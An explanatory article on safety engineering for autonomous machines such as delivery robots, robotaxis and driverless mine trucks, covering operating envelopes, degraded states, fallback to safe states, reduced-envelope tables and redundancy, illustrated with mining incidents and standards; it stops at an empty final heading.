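# Testing autonomous systems in degraded states, and designing override and recovery, before widening their operating envelope

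## Operating envelopes, degraded states and fallback

Autonomous machines such as robotaxis, driverless mine trucks, drones and delivery robots work without a person continuously steering them. Their makers design each one to operate within limits, such as particular streets or haul roads, a top speed, certain weather and one kind of job, which together form its operating envelope. The machine should manage alone inside the envelope, but parts of it will still fail there, and someone must then be able to stop it, correct it and return it to service. Engineers who work on this problem test machines with components deliberately disabled and build ways to stop and recover them. They hold off on higher speeds, harder places and larger fleets until the test results justify them.

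When a machine has a human operator, the operator can handle many faults that its designers did not plan for. A van driver whose headlights fail at dusk, for example, slows down, puts the hazard lights on and looks for somewhere to stop. A driverless van has only the responses that its designers and their training data supplied. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists as one of the field's main difficulties that responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester once a machine takes physical actions without human control.

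One example can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A six-wheeled delivery robot, about the size of a picnic cooler, is crossing a street 12 metres wide. It navigates using cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Four metres into the crossing, the lidar stops sending data. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot needs a little over five seconds to reach the far side.

### The envelope

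An operating envelope sets limits on place, speed, weather, task and fleet size. For this robot, it might allow travel on pavements and signalled crossings in one district, at up to 1.5 metres per second, in daylight and when there is no snow, with parcels under ten kilograms and at most twenty robots out at once.

Road-vehicle engineers use a narrower term, the operational design domain (ODD), from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which also defines the levels of driving automation. The ODD is the set of operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a system or feature. It includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One of the document's examples is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles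 per hour. Another is a truck that carries parts by day from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, on prescribed roads only. SAE International (2026) has since issued a revised edition with reworded short descriptions of the levels. Strictly, the taxonomy does not cover a pavement robot, which is not a motor vehicle on a roadway, but its terms describe one well enough.

The edge of an envelope is often blurred. SAE International gives the example of a motorway system that needs visible lane lines and reaches a short stretch where they have faded. The system continues for a while using its map and the vehicle ahead. When the lines disappear again for longer, it prompts a person to take over. Someone had to decide in advance how long the system could continue without visible lines.

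A percentage can also mislead readers about how much a machine does inside its envelope. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) describes a robot in Seoul whose remote staff still steer it through every crosswalk, jam and stuck wheel. On a one-kilometre trip, the remaining 0.8 percent is eight metres, roughly the width of a two-lane street. If people steer at every crossing, then crossings lie outside the envelope in which the robot works on its own. The robot in the example above does cross alone, which makes its dead lidar a harder problem.

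### Faults and insufficiencies

A machine is in a degraded state when it still runs but something it relies on is impaired, such as a sensor, motor, computer or radio link. The impaired thing can also be outside the machine, such as a traffic signal that has gone dark. The robot with the dead lidar is in a degraded state because of a fault, meaning that a part of it broke.

Suppose the lidar is fine and a cyclist turns into the street. The robot detects and tracks the cyclist but wrongly predicts that the cyclist will go straight on. Nothing broke, but the design could not cope with the situation. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency. In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers faults and ISO 21448 covers insufficiencies. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case of insufficiency. A test car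 turning right at a T-junction detected and tracked a pedestrian correctly but failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross, and it did not slow down until the human driver took over.

The distinction matters because one kind of problem is easier for the system to detect than the other. A dead lidar leaves a gap in the data, which a simple watchdog circuit can detect, but a wrong prediction has the same format as a right one, so a check for missing data won't catch it.

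Fu and colleagues examined more than 2,500 disengagements that companies testing automated cars in California had reported for 2021. A disengagement occurs when the automated system stops driving, either because a human driver takes over or because the system hands back control. They could classify over 90 percent of the data, and insufficiencies caused about five times as many disengagements as faults did. They also watched 32 published road-test videos, covering a little over ten hours of driving by nine brands of system, and found 71 scenarios with an insufficiency. They judged that 62 of these could have led to a collision or other hazard if the driver had not stepped in or if other road users had behaved differently.

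These figures are old, and they were imprecise even when new. Companies described their disengagements in very different detail. The researchers counted a fault only where a company clearly reported one, so some faults may have ended up in other categories. Disengagements are also a poor measure of danger, since a cautious driver produces more of them, and published videos are not a random sample of driving. The exact ratio should not be applied to a robotaxi fleet of 2026, still less to pavement robots. I still expect the general direction to hold for pavement robots, because *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* (McClure, 2026) attributes much of their trouble to failures to follow the rules of the road or sidewalk, and a robot can fail in that way with every part in working order.

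So an engineer who only unplugs sensors will miss a large share of what goes wrong. The two kinds of trouble also combine. In a simulation, Fu and colleagues gave three driving programs identical traffic. The most capable, Baidu's Apollo, detected a fast-moving cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's path. Autoware.Auto, a less capable program, detected the same cyclist earlier. A vehicle that could switch between them might have detected the cyclist sooner, but losing Autoware.Auto would expose Apollo's weakness again. Similarly, the cameras on the robot at the crossing may do badly against low sun, and nobody would have known while the lidar compensated.

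### Fallback and the safe state

Fallback is what the machine, or a person, does when normal operation cannot continue. In SAE International's scheme, a relevant failure or leaving the operational design domain (ODD) can trigger it. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after requesting a takeover. At Level 4, the system must be able to manage the fallback by itself. A robot on a crossing with nobody aboard needs the same ability unless someone is already watching through its cameras.

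According to the same document, driving and fallback are separate functions, and a system that can do one cannot necessarily do the other. For example, ten thousand street crossings with a working lidar are almost no evidence that a robot can cross a street without it. Much of the case for testing with faults rests on this point.

A fallback is meant to bring the system to a safe state, meaning one whose risk is acceptable in that situation. For road vehicles, the standard term for this state is minimal risk condition, and the manoeuvre that reaches it, whether a stop in lane or a move to the roadside, is the minimal risk manoeuvre. SAE International defines the condition as a stable, stopped state intended to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples involving sensors. A car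 on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might pull on to the hard shoulder and brake gently to a stop. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop immediately.

The shuttle looks like the closer match for the robot, which can stop in less than a metre with moderate braking. But the robot would then be standing in a traffic lane with the lights about to change. Continuing for five seconds on cameras alone could be better, or worse if the sun is shining into them. A stopped robot can also block the pavement. In MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*, a councillor in Glendale, California, describes broken-down delivery robots causing obstructions.

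The official wording has changed, perhaps for this reason. BSI's first version, from January 2020, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". Every version since June 2020 has required only a stop that reduces the risk. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the American term ambiguous. An amendment proposed during work on the UN's 2026 regulation on automated driving replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs. Drones and aircraft cannot always stop in mid-air, so they need a broader idea, and "safe state" covers them as well.

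A fail-safe machine stops or shuts down after a fault, as the robot does if its brakes clamp whenever power is lost. A fail-operational machine keeps a reduced function running, for instance with a second computer and enough camera coverage to creep to the kerb at half speed. Engineers often call this limp-home mode. A fail-operational design costs more because it needs spare parts and separate testing of the reduced function. A fail-safe stop is usually enough on a wide pavement but may not be on a crossing, so an operator who keeps the robots off crossings can use the cheaper design.

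According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, a mandatory standard that takes effect in China on 1 July 2027 sets fallback requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, covering how they trigger and carry out minimum-risk strategies.

### Override, recovery and common causes

Override means any way for a person to stop, correct or take over the machine. On the robot, it could be a red button on the lid or a staff member in an office across town. SAE International distinguishes two ways distant staff can help. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice and the machine does all the driving. In one SAE example, a vehicle has stopped in front of a large object in its lane. An assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. In remote driving, the person steers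 and brakes in real time. Either could get the robot off the crossing if the radio link holds, but remote driving also needs video with little delay.

Recovery is everything between reaching a safe state and returning to normal service. SAE International describes a campus delivery vehicle that parks at the roadside after a failure, and a remote driver who then brings it back to its yard. To complete the recovery, somebody still has to find out why the part failed, repair it, and decide that the vehicle is fit to go out again.

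All of this gets harder when one event impairs many components or machines at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Water in a single connector might disable both the lidar and the rear camera. When delivery robots blocked a Chicago pavement in 2026, their operator, Coco, blamed one deployment error that had made several of them reroute at the same time, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

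Events like this upset staffing plans. Rojas describes remote staff who each watch twenty robots or more. If each of twenty robots needs two minutes of help an hour, one person has forty minutes of work an hour and can cope as long as the calls are spread out. But if one bad update stops all twenty at once, the last robot waits 38 minutes for help, possibly on a crossing.

### The order of work

The test team first defines a small operating envelope. For each failure that could plausibly happen inside it, the team chooses a safe state and builds the means of override and recovery. It then tests the machine with those faults present, and has real staff stop and retrieve it. After that, the team widens the envelope by one step and repeats the process. This practice comes from flight testing, where pilots start well inside a new aircraft's calculated limits and move outwards a little at a time,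 while engineers check the data from each point before clearing the next.

The reason for doing things in this order is that a wider envelope multiplies both the number of failures and the harm that each can do. As a rough model, the expected harm per year is

H = N × t × λ × q × c

where N is the number of machines, t the hours each one runs in a year, λ the failures per hour, q the share of failures in which the fallback does not work, and c the average harm when it does not.

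This example uses invented numbers. Ten robots each run 1,000 hours a year at walking pace and fail once every 500 hours, so the fleet has 20 failures a year. If the fallback goes wrong in 5 percent of them, the operator has one uncontrolled failure a year. If the operator expands to 100 robots and adds night and rain, which double the failure rate, the fleet has 400 failures a year, 20 of them uncontrolled. If the robots also travel twice as fast, their kinetic energy quadruples. Assuming, crudely, that harm is proportional to kinetic energy, each uncontrolled failure does four times the harm, and yearly harm is 80 times what it was. To bring harm back to the old level, the share of failures in which the fallback goes wrong would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.06 percent, or one in 1,600.

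In practice q would probably rise on its own, because a fallback that relies on cameras works less well at night. q is also the term that safe states, override and testing can reduce. Engineers can work on it with far less risk while a failure means a stalled robot that somebody can walk over and pick up.

Fu and colleagues also list a restricted ODD as one way to deal with insufficiencies, since a machine that never operates in rain avoids the problems that rain triggers. They note that restrictions can make a system less useful.

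The argument has difficulties. Ten robots with 20 failures a year give very little information about q, so an operator who waits for failures will learn slowly. Causing failures on purpose speeds this up, but only for those someone has thought of, and some appear only in the wider envelope. A pilot in dry weather, for example, will not reveal that connectors flood in the rain. Also, if a machine is already safer than the human driver it would replace, each extra month in a small envelope leaves people exposed to the greater risk. This objection applies much more to small steps with long waits between them than to putting the stop button and recovery crew in place first, since a larger fleet will need both anyway.

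## Specifying the envelope and its reduced versions

Specifying an operating envelope largely means replacing words like "daylight" with measurable quantities. If a delivery robot is allowed out only "in daylight", its operator has to decide when dusk begins. A minimum of 400 lux at the front camera is easier to follow, because the robot can measure the light and stop work when it gets too dark. Once these limits are set, engineers work out how they should change when part of the machine fails.

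### Attributes that someone can measure

For road vehicles at Levels 3 and 4, the international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a common format for such limits. An engineer works down a hierarchy of headings and sets a limit under each. The headings cover static attributes, such as road types, junctions and signs, and attributes that change from hour to hour, such as weather, light, traffic and radio coverage. ISO uses a separate term, target operational domain, for the conditions a vehicle will actually meet where it works. An operator can compare these conditions with the ODD to plan ahead. For example, if the ODD requires 100 metres of visibility and the district has fog on thirty mornings a year, the fleet will be idle or restricted on those mornings.

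Limits set separately for each condition do not guarantee safety when conditions combine. A car may be safe at 60 km/h, safe in rain and safe at night, but unsafe at 60 km/h on a rainy night. Five attributes with four possible values each make 1,024 combinations, so engineers test a sample and have to argue that the rest are safe. Sun (2022), in *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, objected that existing methods did not express the ODD directly in numbers. Perception software that has learned from examples makes limits harder to specify, because engineers cannot tell from the program how much rain it tolerates.

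### From failures to degraded states

An envelope written this way assumes that the machine has no faults. To find out how failures change the envelope, engineers usually start with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). They take one component at a time, list the ways it can fail, and trace the effect of each failure on the whole machine. A forward lidar, for example, can stop working, slip out of alignment, deliver its data late or get covered in mud.

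A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for a robotaxi can have thousands of rows, but an engineer planning reduced envelopes needs far fewer, because many failures take away the same ability. Mud, fog and a failed long-range lidar all shorten the car's forward view, so one entry can cover all three.

FMEA tends to miss accidents that happen while every part is working. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study of mine automation for a US government institute, describes one from Western Australia. In October 2018, a driverless truck had stopped on a ramp, and other trucks were passing it in a single lane. A worker climbed into the stopped truck and drove it away manually. It had not yet begun to broadcast its position, so the control system of a second truck approaching from behind had no record of it there, and the two collided.

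System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) suits this kind of case better. Engineers start from the accidents they want to prevent, map who or what controls what, and ask how each command could do harm if it came too early, too late or not at all. They would find the collision on the ramp by asking what happens if someone drives off before the position broadcast starts. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite a 2022 comparison by Hassall and colleagues of four methods, including STPA and a variant of FMEA. The researchers found hazardous interactions between people and machines with every method, but each had weaknesses, and they suggested combining them.

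### The speed cap and the table of reduced envelopes

A shorter view and weaker brakes both call for a lower top speed, and a little mechanics gives the figure. A vehicle at speed v covers v·t metres during its reaction time t, before the brakes take hold. It then covers v²/(2a) metres while it slows at a constant rate a. To stop short of a stationary obstacle that comes into view at the edge of its sensing range R, it needs

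v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ R

and solving for v gives

v ≤ √(a²t² + 2aR) − a·t

With t = 1 s and a = 4 m/s², a range of 120 metres allows about 27 m/s and a range of 60 metres about 18 m/s. Halving the range reduces the allowed speed by only about a third, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

R should be the distance at which the car reliably detects the smallest object it must stop for, perhaps a dark tyre on dark asphalt. This may be far less than the range on the sensor's data sheet. The reaction time includes the time the software takes to confirm the detection. The formula assumes a level road and a stationary obstacle, so the car needs extra distance to stop for an oncoming vehicle.

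The table below applies it to a hypothetical robotaxi that is normally allowed to drive on a motorway at up to 95 km/h. Speeds are rounded down to the nearest 5 km/h.

| Degraded state | Reduced envelope | Restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Forward range down to 60 m | 65 km/h; leave the motorway at the next exit | When the range has stayed above 120 m for ten minutes |
| Braking down to 2 m/s² | 70 km/h; longer gaps; no new passengers | After a workshop repair and brake test |
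| Both of the above | 45 km/h; ordinary streets only; no new passengers | When either problem clears, under the rule for the other |
| Backup computer in charge, reaction time 2 s | 85 km/h; finish the trip, then return empty | After a workshop check |
| Link to remote staff lost | Finish the trip on routes without roadworks; no new passengers | When the link has held for ten minutes |
| Position error above half a metre | Stop, at the roadside if the car can still follow the lane markings | When a person has confirmed the position |
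| Any combination not listed | Stop | When a person releases the car |

The third row shows why a designer can't apply the stricter of two single-fault limits. That rule would allow 65 km/h, but at that speed the car would need about 100 metres to stop and would have only 60 in view. But fifty degraded states make 1,225 pairs, and no team will write a sensible row for each. One alternative is for the car to calculate its limits from its current condition.

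### Calculating a smaller envelope on the move

Engineers at the German Aerospace Center call the result an adaptive ODD. *Adaptive Operational Design Domain* (Mut, Sauter and colleagues, 2024) separates what a car can do from what its ODD requires. In the paper's example, the brakes can deliver 3 kilonewtons and the ODD requires no more than 2. If a fault cuts the brakes to 2.3 kilonewtons, they are still sufficient and the ODD doesn't change. If it cuts them to 1.5, the system lowers the top speed or lengthens the gap to other vehicles to get a smaller ODD that requires at most 0.98. If it can't find a smaller ODD that works, the car performs something like a minimal risk manoeuvre. Mut and colleagues want to avoid this where possible, since stopping in an unfamiliar or dangerous place carries its own risk.

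In their example, the healthy car and the car with 1.5 kilonewtons of braking force each keep a third of their force in reserve as a margin. The car with 2.3 kilonewtons keeps only 13 percent, yet its envelope is the same as the healthy car's. Their slides also reduce speed in proportion to the loss of braking force. Under their formula for braking distance, a car with half the force can still travel at 71 percent of the speed, so the proportional rule is conservative.

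Too low a speed limit makes the car useless. In a simulator demonstration with one run capped at 5 m/s and another at 2 m/s, the car avoided a collision in both runs but reached its goal in only one.

*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026), from a team led from the University of York, addresses conditions outside the original ODD. It divides a crewless ship's surroundings into 18 situations, based on whether each of two types of nearby vessel is absent, few or many, and whether the time to a possible collision is short or long. Tests supply the probability of moving from each situation to any other, or to a failure. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the present state. Software can use it to calculate the chance of a failure within the next 50 situations.

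Each situation then gets a criticality score, the amount by which it misses a safety requirement. If the requirement is a 0.96 chance of success and the model gives 0.85, the score is 0.11. At sea, the system updates the probabilities from what it observes. When a requirement no longer holds, the system rules out the situation with the worst score, recalculates, and repeats if necessary. For this ship, ruling out a situation meant making a crash stop when it arose. Vázquez and colleagues randomly changed the probabilities in 20 simulated variants. A ship with a fixed controller broke the requirements in all 20, and the adaptive method restored compliance in 14.

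The guarantee in this first test is weaker than the word "guaranteed" suggests. One requirement was that the chance of a near-collision within 50 situations stay below 95 percent, which still allows a risk of almost 6 percent in each situation. The model also treats a ship that enters a ruled-out situation as staying there forever without failing, so the calculation assumes that the crash stop works. Vázquez and colleagues acknowledge that a system may be unable to detect that it has left its ODD. The method can react to another vessel only if the ship has detected and correctly classified it.

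### Driverless trucks at mines

Mining companies have run driverless haul trucks commercially since 2008. Komatsu alone commissioned its 1,000th, a model that carries 290 tonnes, in April 2026, according to Power Progress' *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone* (2026). Unlike a city, a mine can control who enters the area where the trucks operate.

*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), guidance from the state's mining regulator, the Department of Mines and Petroleum, advises mines to control entry to autonomous areas, keep crewed vehicles apart where possible, and "start simple and small". It suggests restricted modes after some non-critical faults. It also says a driverless operation should be at least as safe as a crewed one, even when the trucks lose contact with the control system. Mines must tell the regulator when a truck fails to stop on command, but not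 when one fails to start.

Some mines still start at that scale. EACON's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026) describes six trucks that work one pit of a gold mine during the day, while the site team trains for the night shift.

The international standard for these machines is ISO 17757 (ISO, 2019), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2024. According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, it requires the system to detect when its position data, terrain map or perception is no longer good enough, and to keep the machine in a safe state when that happens or when communications fail. What counts as good enough depends on each mine's risk assessment.

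Haight and Burgess-Limerick reviewed the Western Australian regulator's incident summaries for January 2010 to May 2021. They found 61 incidents involving automated machines, 53 of which involved haul trucks. Ten were losses of traction on wet roads. In eighteen, a crewed vehicle got in a driverless truck's way, and seven of those ended in a collision.

#### Wet roads

The speed formula partly explains why water is a problem. Suppose a truck can see 60 metres ahead and reacts in one second. On dry gravel it might slow at 2.5 m/s², which allows 54 km/h. On a slippery surface, where it slows at only 1 m/s², the limit falls to 36 km/h. But if that slippery surface is on a ramp that drops one metre in ten, gravity cancels nearly all of the braking, and the truck can hardly stop from any speed. The mine has to close the ramp because lowering the speed limit would not help.

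In July 2017, an empty truck was descending a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost grip. It slowed to 9 km/h, then left its programmed path. This triggered its fallback, emergency braking, which relied on the grip it had just lost, and the truck slid into the roadside earth bank. Investigators blamed overwatering of the road, which mines spray to keep down dust, and concluded that the truck had operated as designed.

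#### Loss of the radio network

At BHP's Jimblebar mine, trucks stopped at once when they lost the network, and the abrupt stops often carried them out of their lanes.

People sent to fetch a stopped truck can also misjudge why it stopped. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes two trucks that halted when a communications trailer failed. They stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost their link and the system was holding a protective bubble around those vehicles. Staff assumed that the trucks themselves had lost their link and sent two operators to drive them back. When staff switched off the last of the disconnected vehicles, the bubble disappeared. The trucks sounded their horns twice and moved off on their previous command just as the operators were about to board. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other got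 out of the way.

The trucks were in exception mode, which can end by itself, not in suspended mode, in which people may approach. From the ground, a truck looks parked in either mode, and the operators did not notice the indicator light that distinguishes them. WorkSafe Western Australia recommended that mines define the states in which people may approach a truck and make them recognisable in the field. This is also a good reason for a table of reduced envelopes to include what ends each restriction.

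#### Positioning and mixed traffic

ISO 17757 requires a machine to have enough redundancy to stay in a safe state when it loses one source of position data. But good positioning doesn't protect against collisions with things the machine fails to detect. At the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in 2019, a semi-autonomous bulldozer reversed into a crewed excavator. According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, it kept hitting the excavator for about 14 seconds because its program was still driving it towards its GPS target. The mine had a rule against crewed machines in an active bulldozer's working strip, but no collision-avoidance system was running.

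A correct position on an incorrect map can also be dangerous. In 2014 a control room sent a truck at Jimblebar through a right turn that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* states that a water cart was coming the other way. The truck, travelling at about 40 km/h, could not stop in time, and the cart's driver suffered minor injuries. A display in the cart showed the truck's planned path, but the driver was not fully aware of it.

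#### Incident rates

Figures on overall safety favour driverless trucks, but by very different amounts. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report Rio Tinto's near-collision rates as 0.27 per million truck hours at driverless sites and 2.76 at crewed ones, but warn that the two groups of sites may differ in other ways. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, counted all safety incidents at one Western Australian mine and found a much smaller gap, with 866 per million hours for driverless trucks and 968 for crewed ones. The most common hazard also changed, from drivers' lack of awareness to the condition of the road. This is consistent with the industry having controlled the hazards it can fence off better than those caused by weather.

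### When the machine cannot detect the edge

A driverless truck can detect a lost radio link as easily as the delivery robot detects a dead lidar, but a wet road is much harder to detect. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that wet-road slides made up 27 percent of the driverless-truck incidents at Jimblebar. A human driver sees the rain, slows down and warns other drivers by radio. The driverless trucks depended on traction control, which reacts only after the wheels start to slip, and on people to mark slow zones in the control system.

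On 16 March 2019, one driverless truck slid into another in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar mine. They were travelling at 27 and 14 km/h, and nobody was hurt. The regulator's director of mine safety said BHP had not limited the trucks' speed for the unexpected rain, according to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*. So a suitable reduced envelope was available, but nobody had applied it. The state's code of practice offered little help beyond a general remark about ceasing operations in adverse weather.

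A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let d be the share of dangerous occasions on which the restriction comes on in time, and r the fraction of the risk that remains when it does. The risk left over is

(1 − d) + d·r

Suppose a wet-road speed limit removes 90 percent of the risk of a slide (r = 0.1), but takes effect in time on only 80 percent of wet occasions (d = 0.8). Then 28 percent of the original risk remains. A perfect speed limit would reduce that to 20 percent, while keeping the original limit and raising d to 95 percent would reduce it to below 15 percent. Once the reduced envelope is reasonable, improving detection usually reduces risk more than refining the limits further.

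People can do some of that detection. Fully Loaded reported that after the 2019 collisions, the Western Australian regulator called it critical that operators verify local conditions. But the controllers who must act on the reports are busy and may be in another city. Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote one who said controllers averaged 25 trucks each.

Software can do part of the work. Sun proposes that a car compare the lane markings and landmarks it detects with those on its map. A Bayesian network, a model that combines uncertain pieces of evidence, then estimates whether the car has left its ODD. Runtime monitors use checks like this to trigger a fallback. The checks work best for things that appear on the map. They miss changes that neither the map nor the perception software registers, as happened when Waymo's robotaxis missed construction zones.

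For attributes that a machine measures badly, the operator can make the cautious assumption the default. The trucks would then run at wet-road speed unless a recent test had found the road dry. Permission to go faster would lapse after an hour or once a water cart had passed, which the system already tracks. The mine would lose some tonnage on dry days when nobody tested the road, but a forgotten test would slow the trucks rather than leave them running too fast, as a forgotten speed limit did at Jimblebar.

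## Choosing a safe state for each failure

Several rows of the robotaxi's table of reduced envelopes end with the car stopping. How safe that is depends on where it stops. If a car waits twenty minutes for help in a motorway lane that carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, 400 drivers have to brake or steer around it. Full braking may also lead to a rear-end collision or a loss of grip, as Beyerer, Doll and colleagues warn in *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*.

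To compare two stopping places, a designer can add the risk of getting there to the risk of waiting there:

R = m + n × p

where m is the chance of a crash during the manoeuvre, n the number of vehicles that pass while the car waits, and p the chance that any one of them hits it. Suppose p is 1 in 20,000 for a car in the lane and 1 in a million for a car on the shoulder (both figures are invented). With 400 vehicles passing, the waiting risk is 2 percent in the lane and 0.04 percent on the shoulder. Moving over is the better choice as long as it adds less than about 2 percent to the risk of a crash. A car with working sensors should manage that easily, but a car that cannot see what is beside it may be safer staying in the lane. On a side street where ten vehicles pass in the same time, the waiting risk in the lane is only 0.05 percent, so a risky manoeuvre is hardly ever worth it.

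### A ranking of safe states

Because the best safe state depends on the failure, designers prepare several and rank them. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) argue for such hierarchies in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*. They start from the safety case, the documented argument that a car is safe, which covers only the car's ODD. That argument holds only if the car can stay inside its ODD throughout its operation, and they discuss the minimal risk condition as a way to ensure this. A damaged car therefore needs a safe state within reach at every point on every route.

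Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi company that belonged mostly to General Motors (GM), ranked its cars' degraded states by how much driving ability remained. Documents that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator describe five states, DS1 to DS5. A car in DS1 has a harmless fault and keeps working until the end of its shift. In DS2 it finishes its trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot. In DS3 it pulls over and waits for staff to collect it. A car in DS4 has lost part of its main driving system, and a backup steers it clear of places such as junctions while it slows down. In DS5 the main system has failed completely and the car stops quickly in its lane.

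ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), applies only to the lower part of such a ranking, since a minimal risk manoeuvre begins when the car can no longer keep driving. ISO distinguishes a straight stop, in which the car only brakes, an in-lane stop, in which it also steers to follow the lane, and a road-shoulder stop. This part of the standard sets requirements and tests for the first two. The car should stop in the safest way, not necessarily the quickest, and may break traffic rules to do so. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the car cannot return to normal driving automatically. ISO left out how a car should decide to start the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the triggers.

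The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, an industry group, prefers that a car park outside the lane, but its *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) lists cases in which stopping in the car's path is acceptable or unavoidable. They include a broken axle, a flooded road, a sudden white-out, redundant sensors that contradict one another, and a swarm of insects that blinds several sensors at once. The consortium did not settle when a car trying to park should give up and stop where it is, and asked standards bodies to develop criteria. That decision matters more when many cars stop together, as robotaxis did in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

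### What each option needs

Each step up the ranking needs more of the car to be working.

| Safe state | What must still work | What can rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the trip or return to the depot | All driving functions, with a backup for whatever failed | Loss of a function that has no backup |
| Stop on the shoulder | Brakes, steering and propulsion; a view of the lane markings, the shoulder and nearby traffic; power for the whole manoeuvre | A dead camera on the shoulder side; a blocked shoulder; a nearly empty backup battery |
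| Stop in lane | Brakes and steering; a view of the lane markings | A dead front camera; a steering failure |
| Straight stop | Brakes | A brake failure; a bend |

A straight stop can be unsafe on a bend because the car leaves its lane. At 90 km/h, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 78 metres to stop. On a bend with a 500-metre radius, a straight stop would leave it about six metres to one side, in the next lane or against the barrier. From 50 km/h, it would end up only about 60 centimetres to one side. A designer who relies on straight stops therefore has to limit speed on bends before anything fails.

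Reserve power also limits the choice. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommends that a car capable of about 120 km/h always keep enough power for a controlled stop and have a way to stay still afterwards without power. Braking from that speed at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 17 seconds. Driving to an exit two kilometres away at 60 km/h takes two minutes, so that option needs backup power for about seven times as long. In stop-and-go traffic, the battery might run out before the car reaches the roadside, so the car has to begin its final stop while it still has enough charge to finish.

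Sensor failures also remove options, though less obviously. *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System Under Multiple Conditions* (2026), from Keio University in Japan, examines these failures for a motorway car with one lidar, eight radars and four cameras. If the front camera fails, the car can't see the lane markings and should not change lanes or try to follow its current lane, so its remaining option is to stop in a straight line. If the camera on the shoulder side fails, the car can't judge whether the shoulder is usable and should stay in its lane. If the lidar and the radars covering one area fail together, the car can't detect vehicles in that area.

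In those blind areas, the Keio researchers have the software treat a possible vehicle as real. After a failure at the front, it assumes a stationary obstacle where the car last detected the vehicle ahead, or 200 metres away if there was none. After a failure at the rear, it assumes a vehicle approaching at the speed limit. In one simulation, the car lost its forward lidar and radar at 90 km/h while another vehicle was closing in from 50 metres behind. The car held its speed three times during the stop to give that driver room, and came to rest 1.3 metres short of the imaginary obstacle. That margin is thin, the result comes from one of only three scenarios, and the researchers assumed that the driver behind would react within two seconds. The simulation still shows how braking too hard and braking too late can both be dangerous in the same stop.

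### Room at the roadside

Even a fully working car can't pull over if the road has no space for it. *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles* (García García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues, 2026) compares hard shoulders, emergency refuge lanes and "safe harbors" (separate holding areas). Refuge lanes are easier to reach than safe harbors but closer to moving traffic. The paper reports experimental measurements of refuge lane capacity, calculates the capacity of safe harbors, and proposes layouts for different kinds of highway and interchange. The work is presented as a first step, since the space needed depends on how many vehicles are automated and what their ODDs exclude.

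A rough calculation shows why those two things matter. A motorway that carries 2,000 vehicles an hour in one direction at 100 km/h has 20 vehicles on each kilometre, so refuges two kilometres apart have 40 vehicles between them. If a tenth of those are automated cars whose ODD excludes heavy rain, four cars will need the same refuge at once when a cloudburst starts. If half are automated, twenty will need it, and more will arrive from behind. A layout that copes with isolated breakdowns could run out of room in heavy rain, and the cars that didn't fit would stop in the lanes.

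### When spare parts are worth their cost

A machine that works in places where it cannot safely stand still, like the delivery robot on its crossing, needs a fail-operational design with duplicate parts. Duplicate parts work best when the machine relies on the remaining one only briefly after the other fails. Suppose a car has two computers, each of which fails on average once in 10,000 hours. After one has failed, the chance that the other fails during a two-minute drive to a safe place is 1 in 300,000. If the car keeps driving for the remaining six hours of its shift, the chance is about 1 in 1,700. A car with no second backup should therefore head for its safe state once one computer fails, even though it still drives well.

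The second computer also doubles the number of computer failures. In a fleet of 500 cars that each run ten hours a day, one computer per car gives a failure every two days, and two per car give a failure every day. But nearly all those failures end with a car at the roadside or in the workshop instead of a disabled car in a traffic lane. The calculation leaves out common-cause failures, such as a bug in software that both computers run. These can stop both computers at once, so the car also needs brakes that can stop it without either.

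### Machines that cannot simply stop

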